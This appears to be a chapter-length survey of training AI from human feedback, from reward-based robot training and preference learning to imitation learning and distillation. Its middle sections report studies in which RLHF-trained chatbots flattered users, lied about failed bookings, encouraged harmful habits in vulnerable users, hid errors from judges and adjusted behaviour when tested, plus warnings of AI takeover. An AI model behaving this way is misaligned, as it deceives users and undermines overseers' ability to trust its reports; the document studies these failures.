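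The same group later ran a larger study, reported in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). In three sets of experiments, people were again strongly inclined to use feedback to signal the behaviour they wanted.

Using feedback this way also makes sense because the feedback can stay useful after it stops. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a toddler who is trying to open a box. Her mother encourages her and then leaves, and the toddler keeps trying until the box opens. If she had been working for the encouragement, she should have given up once it stopped. Instead, she took it to mean that she was on the right track, which was still useful to know after her mother had gone. Someone training a robot would presumably also want to stop giving feedback eventually.

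### Whether feedback depends on the learner's habits

TAMER and COACH both avoid the loop, but they make different assumptions about whether the same action should always get the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green tiles but isn't the shortest. The researchers compared the feedback participants gave for the first step of this route, on a scale from −50 to +50.

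| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise, which contradicts the assumption that feedback depends only on the state and the action. Knox and Stone had suspected this and recommended that TAMER use learning methods that can adapt when a trainer's standards rise.

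The scores don't match the advantage exactly, though. An "alright" dog that takes the "alright" route is doing what it always does, so the advantage is zero, yet these dogs got the lowest average score. Perhaps people were punishing them for failing to improve. The difference between the "alright" and "good" dogs was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that a dog's habits affect the feedback it gets but doesn't establish that the feedback follows the advantage formula.

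MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot with COACH and TAMER, using a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that combined several skills and tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

The researchers then constructed a case in which the forgetting happens every time. The trainer first taught the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, rewarding it with many quick button presses that added up to a large reward. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still in front of both a ball and a cylinder, the trainer pressed the button once, and the robot drove forward. TAMER had predicted a large reward and received a small one, so it lowered its prediction for staying still until driving forward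 looked better. Under COACH, any praise for an action makes that action more likely. The comparison is informal, since one of the researchers did all the training, but TAMER's learning rule explains the failure.

The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and a person needs 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the robot had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a button press arrived. To compensate, COACH credits an action from six steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record that gives earlier actions a share of the credit. With a +1, that share halved for about every half second further back an action was, while with a +4 it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once.

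A trace gives an early action credit for later praise, which partly restores the summing of feedback that TAMER and the basic COACH rule avoid. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH with a trace still converges when feedback equals the advantage. The advantages of later actions average to zero, so including them has no effect on average. The steady praise people gave the virtual dogs doesn't average to zero, so a robot with a long trace might start circling after all.

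### Comparisons and the summed-reward assumption

All these methods need a trainer who watches the agent learn. That was impractical for Atari games, where an agent may need thousands of hours of play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by training a reward model on human comparisons. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The system trained several reward models and selected pairs of clips for which their predictions differed.

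| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear progress on most, but often below training on the true score |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
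| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Most comparisons took three to five seconds, and each benchmark task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 they spent on computing. The backflip was the most persuasive result because nobody had written a reward function for it.

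In the game Q*bert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. People had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies.

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn choices between clips into rewards, assuming that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards within it, its *partial return*. But their experiments suggest that people may judge clips differently. In the driving game Enduro, the agent rarely overtook another car by chance, so ordinary reinforcement learning had little to learn from. The raters preferred clips in which the car was getting closer to overtaking, even though it hadn't scored yet, and the agent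 they trained did better than one trained on the game's score with a comparable algorithm.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the clip that is closer to the best possible decisions. They measure the distance by *regret*. If nothing is left to chance,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

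where V* is the return that a perfect agent would get from that state onwards. Regret is also the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed, if we measure advantage against a perfect policy. COACH measures it against the agent's current policy, so an imperfect agent can earn praise for progress. Under the regret model, a flawless action scores zero and anything worse counts against the clip.

Suppose the robot loses one point for every step it takes before docking, and starts five steps from the dock. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the dock, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the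 first clip 98% of the time.

The two models also differ on luck. Someone who judges by partial return will prefer a clip in which the agent buys a lottery ticket and wins. When chance is involved, the full definition of regret compares expected returns, so buying the ticket counts as a bad decision even if it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how the researcher asks.

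To find out which model fits better, they taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid with roadblocks, coins and sheep. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model by its average prediction error, where guessing gives 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. This means partial return gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 0.54, and regret gave them roughly 0.57. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual choices well.

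When the van learned from fewer than about 100 preferences, the regret model produced near-perfect driving more often than the partial-return model, but with several hundred preferences both models always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those data, a van trained with that model drove worse than one that moved at random.

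They also prove that partial return can leave the goal undetermined. Suppose we change the robot's reward from −1 per step to +1 per step. For two clips of the same length, the change cancels out, so the model predicts the same preferences. But a robot that gains a point for every step will never dock because, like the dog in the garden, it earns more by putting off the end of the task. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, so every run had the same length.

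Regret doesn't have this weakness, because a change that makes docking undesirable also changes which clips contain mistakes. But it requires the person to recognise good decisions, which is hard for a novice. It is also harder to compute, since the learner has to work out what a perfect agent would do under every reward function it considers.

Most systems still assume partial return. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García et al., 2025), for example, uses this assumption to teach robot arms to press buttons and open doors. In its main tests, a program that knows the true reward makes the comparisons, so the results don't measure whether people judge that way.

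### When a learner mistakes regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret and the designer assumes partial return, the reward model learns an approximation of the advantage over a perfect policy instead of a reward. This is less harmful than it sounds. If the approximation were exact, the best action in every state would score zero and all others would score less, so an agent adding up these scores would get the highest possible total, zero, by always taking the best action.

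In practice the scores contain errors, and if these push the total around some loop above zero, the agent will repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task as soon as it can, even when it would do better to continue. In 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that added up the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action each time. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the totals around loops predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

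The errors shrink if some training clips continue after the task has ended, with the agent staying still and receiving zero reward. The reward model learns its zero point from these clips. A designer who is confident that people judge by regret can also avoid the problem entirely by having the agent take the highest-scoring action, as TAMER does.

Chatbot training already works much like this. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of ChatGPT and Llama 2 trained a reward model on people's preferences between replies, then trained the chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn, without adding up scores over the conversation. The code is the same whether the scores are rewards or advantages, but it is hard to see why later turns shouldn't count if they are rewards. The procedure makes sense if they are advantages, because the person has already taken the rest of the conversation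 into account. We cannot tell from the van experiment whether raters think that far ahead when they compare two replies.

### Teachers who score differently

People who agree on the goal and on what a perfect performance looks like may still disagree about how to judge an imperfect one. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The player must find three cards that are all the same or all different in each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill). Each board had only one solution, and the researchers scripted the robot's attempts.

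Nearly everyone gave correct answers full marks. Wrong answers averaged 4.2, and every participant gave more credit for some mistakes than for others. Nine participants scored mainly by how many of the three cards belonged to the solution, seven by how many features obeyed the rule, and 20 by both.

The researchers fitted a simple formula to each person's scores, used it to score millions of simulated attempts on smaller boards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. Like a TAMER agent, each network chose the cards with the highest predicted score. On new boards, the networks found the solution 62.9% of the time on average, with individual networks ranging from 3.2% to 100%.

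Scoring by correct cards and scoring by matching features both rank the solution highest, so a perfect learner could succeed with either. But the networks evidently learned much more easily from some people's partial credit than from others'. The participants' knowledge of machine learning or of the game made no significant difference. Georgiou and colleagues tested only one game and one type of network, and they used formulas in place of the participants, who would have been less consistent. Even with that consistency, the network learned almost nothing from some of the formulas.

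## What happens when an agent is optimised for approval

Feedback can fail even when the learner predicts it perfectly. Suppose a robot sweeps the living room, and every evening its owner looks in from the doorway and gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A robot that learns exactly what earns a thumbs-up may push the dust under the rug, because the owner can't see it there from the doorway.

The argument for expecting this rests on four premises:

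- The owner sees only part of what the robot did. Nobody can see under the rug from the doorway.
- The owner misjudges some of what they do see, and tends to repeat the same mistakes. Random slips average out over many evenings, but dust that never shows in the evening light will fool the owner every time.
- A thumbs-up carries no reason. The owner gives the same one to a clean floor and to a floor that looks clean.
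- The learning algorithm keeps trying variations and makes whatever earned approval more likely.

If some behaviour earns more approval than honest sweeping, the robot will tend to learn it with enough training, even without any wish to deceive. At first, approval and cleanliness rise together, because the easiest way for a bad sweeper to get better ratings is to sweep. Later, when the remaining dust is hard to reach, hiding it under the rug is easier than removing it, and approval can rise without the floor getting any cleaner.

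This won't happen in every task. Hiding the dust may take more effort than removing it, or the robot may never happen to try hiding it under the rug. The argument also doesn't establish how much optimisation is too much, which has to be measured.

Reward models add another gap, because a reward model can wrongly predict whether the owner will think the floor is clean, and the owner can also be wrong about whether it is.

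### Reward model overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to written prompts, then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score while also tracking the gold score.

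They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy π had moved from the starting policy π₀. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log [π(answer | prompt) / π₀(answer | prompt)]

The average is over the new policy's answers. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as the distance.

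They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the starting model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative is to train the model by reinforcement learning. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where α governs the gain and β the eventual loss. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 under best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which means keeping the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or the best of roughly 24 million, the chosen answer is on average no better than one picked at random. With reinforcement learning, the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

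In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit the results when they increased n to 60,000.

Part of the shortfall comes from selection, because the highest-scoring answer out of thousands is likely to be one that the proxy overrates. If the proxy's errors are well-behaved, selection slows the gains but doesn't reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer helps.

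Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

Developers often penalise drift by training the model on the proxy's score minus a multiple of the KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Stopping early does prevent the gold score from declining, but the developer has to know when it peaks and can't tell from the proxy's score.

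Another response is to collect fresh comparisons of the model's current answers and retrain the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had found this necessary in Pong. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit but didn't test it. If the coefficients stay the same in every round, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. Fresh feedback therefore reduces the damage that β describes but doesn't change the selection effect.

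Later work has shown that the problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that adjust the policy directly from preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods when the gold score was replaced with the share of comparisons the model won, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for the length of answers didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

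The newest measurements concern how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Once K exceeds log M, further drift cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

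The researchers tested the dependence on M with a judge model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gains followed the formula closely, even when added noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. They picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and they have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or fresh feedback.

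In both the 2022 and the 2026 experiments, the judge is a program whose verdict is treated as correct. If the program scores mistakes highly, the gold score rises as the agent makes more of them. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and the same problem arises with human judges, who can also approve of mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

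OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things like correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

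The episode fits the argument about the rug well. Someone who presses thumbs-up right after reading a piece of advice hasn't seen how it turns out, and the button doesn't record whether they liked the advice or the compliment that came with it. But the update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up feedback. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI presents its diagnosis as an early assessment.

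OpenAI's tests failed to detect the problem for a similar reason. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These also measure approval, so a model that has become better at winning approval should do well on them. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

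By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Because the company withdrew the entire update, the rollback doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when users like the model. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction later gives users time to find out that advice was bad, but it still measures approval, and users never find out that some advice was bad.

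### Training on users' ratings alone

GPT-4o's training included other reward signals that restrained it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training in which user ratings are the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each batch of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

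In one task the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In a therapy-like setting, some users rewarded the chatbot for supporting a harmful habit, and it learned to encourage those users.

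The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so it is not very surprising that the chatbot learned to behave badly. The more informative result is that when only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a developer who looked at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong.

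Two remedies helped only partly. The researchers made ordinary safety examples up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk the user out of making one, which is harder to detect.

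The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those trained with added safety examples sometimes scored better, although they still encouraged harmful behaviour in vulnerable users. A better benchmark score is therefore not enough to support a developer's claim that sycophancy has decreased. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs on the kind of conversations used in training, which outsiders usually can't do. Even then, the language models they used as judges detected blatant encouragement more reliably than subtle steering.

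The study involved no real users because the researchers thought that letting a chatbot learn manipulation from people would be costly and possibly unethical. Those reasons are fair, but the study therefore doesn't show how common such users are.

### Evaluators who are trying to get it right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and paid them more for correct judgements. These participants therefore had a reason to be strict, whereas users may be easy to win over because they want to hear something pleasant.

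The readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a two-choice question about a long passage. The model also gave an argument for its answer. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from a model's pre-RLHF and post-RLHF versions without knowing which version had produced them.

For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because, in a pilot study, people had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

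| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, but people approved of the output more often because they had become worse at judging it. In one case, their judgments were less accurate than chance. This was not due to a lack of effort, since the readers used the full three minutes for both versions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

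Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

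The obvious remedy is to give the judge better information. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the output was correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem. But training on correctness works only where the answers are already known, and developers use human judges mainly because they don't have those answers.

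The researchers tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it was little better than guessing on their own model.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the result for programs comes from ten students and is barely statistically significant. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about current models or experts who have a whole day. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead people without anyone designing a reward for that purpose.

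### What a partly informed judge teaches

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically how a judge who reasons sensibly can still reward concealment. In their example, an agent installs graphics card drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then try to install a second program, where success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5.

The agent can also run the second installation with error messages switched off. The log then still shows a success but not a failure. The user dislikes a hidden failure more than an open one, so we give it a value of −10. Suppose the installation works half the time.

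The judge sees only the log. If the log ends after the drivers, the agent either stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9. Suppose the judge thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 20%. The judge then values the log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. An open failure is visible in the log, so the judge correctly values it at 1 − 5 = −4. The judge therefore prefers the hidden failure to the open one, although the hidden failure is 5 points worse.

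| What the agent does after the drivers | Average true value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the installation and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the installation and hides errors | 1 | 5 |
| Stops | 1 | −1 |

An agent trained on this judge's comparisons learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent gains approval by making the judge overestimate its work. With these numbers, hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the judge thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 50%.

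A more suspicious judge can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in five. The agent should then stop after the drivers, because stopping is worth 1 and trying the installation is worth −1 on average. But a judge who thinks a hidden failure is 60% likely values stopping at −5. The agent therefore tries the installation with error messages on, so that the judge can see it isn't hiding a failure. The researchers call this *overjustification*: giving up real value to keep the judge from underestimating the work.

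They prove that, in their setting, if the log depends only on what happened and the policy that looks best to the judge isn't the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them wouldn't help.

Fresh feedback doesn't help much either if it comes from the same judge reading the same kind of log. A drift penalty applies to honest and dishonest changes alike, and the dishonest change may be small. If the starting agent hid errors one time in ten, an agent that always hid them would have a KL divergence from it of only 2.3, about the same as from keeping the best of 26 answers.

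A learner could instead take the judge's limited view into account. In four small tests, a learner that knew exactly what the judge would believe after each log found the best policy in three, while the standard method found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were on, so the feedback can fail to show how much the user minds the switch. Outside a simulation, nobody has an exact model of what a judge believes. Letting the judge see more is simpler, though it takes more of the judge's time.

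### When the agent can recognise the test

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold for models that could actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with comparisons, returned to the subject in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

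If an agent behaves differently when it is being tested, observing the test more closely isn't enough. A robot's owner could look under the rug at every inspection and still learn little about what the robot does when nobody is checking.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. The experiments with chatbots and evaluators show that training for approval can teach a model to mislead its judges, but they don't show that such a model will go on to seek power.

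*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview from later that month in which Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows its development. He expects better graders and fixes for individual reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling systems far more capable than people.

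## Learning from demonstrations, corrections and commands

Teaching the robot to reach the living room by steering it there with a remote control avoids some of the problems with training it by approval. A robot that copies its owner doesn't try out ways of earning a thumbs-up, so it won't start hiding dust under the rug unless the owner demonstrates that. But it won't copy the owner perfectly, and small errors can take it to places where the owner never drove it.

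### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to copy a teacher is *behavioural cloning*. The designer records which action the teacher took in each state, then trains a policy to predict the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, so it needs no reward function and no trial and error.

Supervised learning normally assumes that a program's outputs don't affect its later inputs. Mislabeling one photograph, for example, doesn't make a program more likely to mislabel the next. This assumption fails for a robot trained on recordings of its owner's demonstrations. If the robot turns too early in the hall, it ends up with a wheel against the skirting board, a view missing from the recordings because the owner never got stuck there. With no example to follow, the robot may then move even further from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call this *compounding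 error*.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy has an average error rate of ε in the states the teacher visits. Then

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the teacher + εT²

With an average error rate of ε = 0.001 over T = 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10, out of a possible 100. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step, so the robot has a 10% chance of making a mistake on that step. If it makes one and never recovers, it incurs the maximum cost on all 100 steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the limit on the extra cost, and some tasks reach that limit.

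### Asking for instruction where the learner goes wrong

More recordings of good driving don't help much with this, because they all show the same situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose asking the teacher about the situations the learner gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

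1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner attempts the task, and the designer records the states it reaches.
3. The teacher gives the right action for each of those states.
4. The learner trains on everything collected so far and goes back to step 2.

The owner's answers in step 3 are in effect commands, such as "back up, then turn left". In early rounds, the teacher can sometimes take over the controls so that the data don't fill up with states only a beginner would reach.

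The guarantee for DAgger, leaving out a constant, is

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the teacher + uTε

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u = 1, the extra cost in the earlier example is 0.1 instead of 10.

That hundredfold gap is the best case. If a wrong turn sends the robot down the stairs, no teacher can undo it, so *u* can be as large as T and the limit is 10 again. Also, ε for cloning is the error rate in the teacher's states, while ε for DAgger is the error rate in the learner's states, which are more varied and probably harder to act correctly in.

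Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering. The cloned driver didn't improve with more demonstration laps, because they were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because its teacher always jumped from some distance away and never showed what to do right next to one. The learners that practised between lessons did learn what to do there.

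This method takes a lot of the teacher's time. Each lap of the kart race produced about 1,000 images, and the teacher had to give a steering command for every one, including images of situations they would never have got into themselves.

### When cloning is enough

For years, many researchers took the εT² bound to mean that cloning was a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can often avoid this growth if it minimises the *logarithmic loss*, which adds up

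−log π(teacher's action | state)

over every step of every demonstration. For one run, this sum is the negative log-probability that the policy would choose all of the teacher's actions. Training therefore fits whole runs, and doesn't just count wrong steps.

Their argument starts from the first disagreement. Until the learner and the teacher disagree, they pass through the same states. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is driving. The difference between the teacher's states and the learner's, which caused all the trouble, drops out. A run with no disagreement costs nothing extra, and a run with one costs at most R, the largest total reward possible. With *n* demonstrations and N policies to choose from, the learner's shortfall is then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

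shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

The limit doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the task, T. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, it is 14% of R for a task of any length. If each step can earn up to one point, then R = T, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to T, but not to T².

The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly.
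- It must use the same parameters throughout the task, as most neural networks do, and not learn a separate policy for each step.
- The teacher must act consistently. With a teacher who acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² when every step earns reward, and asking questions as DAgger does cannot prevent this in general.

Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walker and an Atari game, and the imitators' shortfall relative to their teachers did not grow with the length of the task. Each imitator had the same network design as its teacher, which guaranteed the first condition. The shortfall did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex teacher.

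They also prove that, under these conditions, no way of questioning the teacher beats cloning on every task. This doesn't contradict the kart experiment, because the kart's controller was a linear formula applied to a picture of 25 by 19 pixels, which probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering.

Length matters again when the learner cannot represent the teacher's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that cloning can choose a policy whose squared distance from the teacher's grows in proportion to T, even when a much closer policy is available. Any method that adds up errors step by step can fail in this way, including the methods that query the teacher. In theory, one procedure avoids this growth, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

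*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the task's length, T, when actions are continuous quantities such as forces or angles, even if disturbances to the system die out by themselves. The proof uses two possible worlds in which the demonstrations look the same. Copying the teacher closely enough for one world makes the robot unstable in the other, where a small error then grows at every step. In a simulation based on this proof, sending the robot no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

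This is a worst case. The walker in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions but showed nothing similar. The result applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time. In the simulation, a policy that chose four or eight actions at once did better than one that chose a new action at every step. Demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies.

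### On-policy distillation

Language models face the same problem, since each *token* (a word or piece of a word) a model generates becomes part of its input for the next one. Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model, a method called *distillation*. Usually the student learns from the teacher's answers, as in cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the answers and the teacher reviews them.

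Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report by an AI company, names DAgger as an inspiration. It scores each token the student writes as

log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far)

and trains the student to raise this score. One example is a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning got the worst scores, while the wrong final answer went unpenalised, since it followed predictably from what came before.

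In this version, the student receives a score for the token it chose, not the right action as in DAgger, so the feedback is evaluative by the definitions used here. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that when training lowers the probability of a bad token, the probabilities of the other tokens rise in proportion to their existing values. A good token that the student considers very unlikely therefore gains almost nothing. To address this, some methods also give the student the teacher's top choices, which is instructional feedback.

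The company quotes results that Alibaba's Qwen team published for one of its small models:

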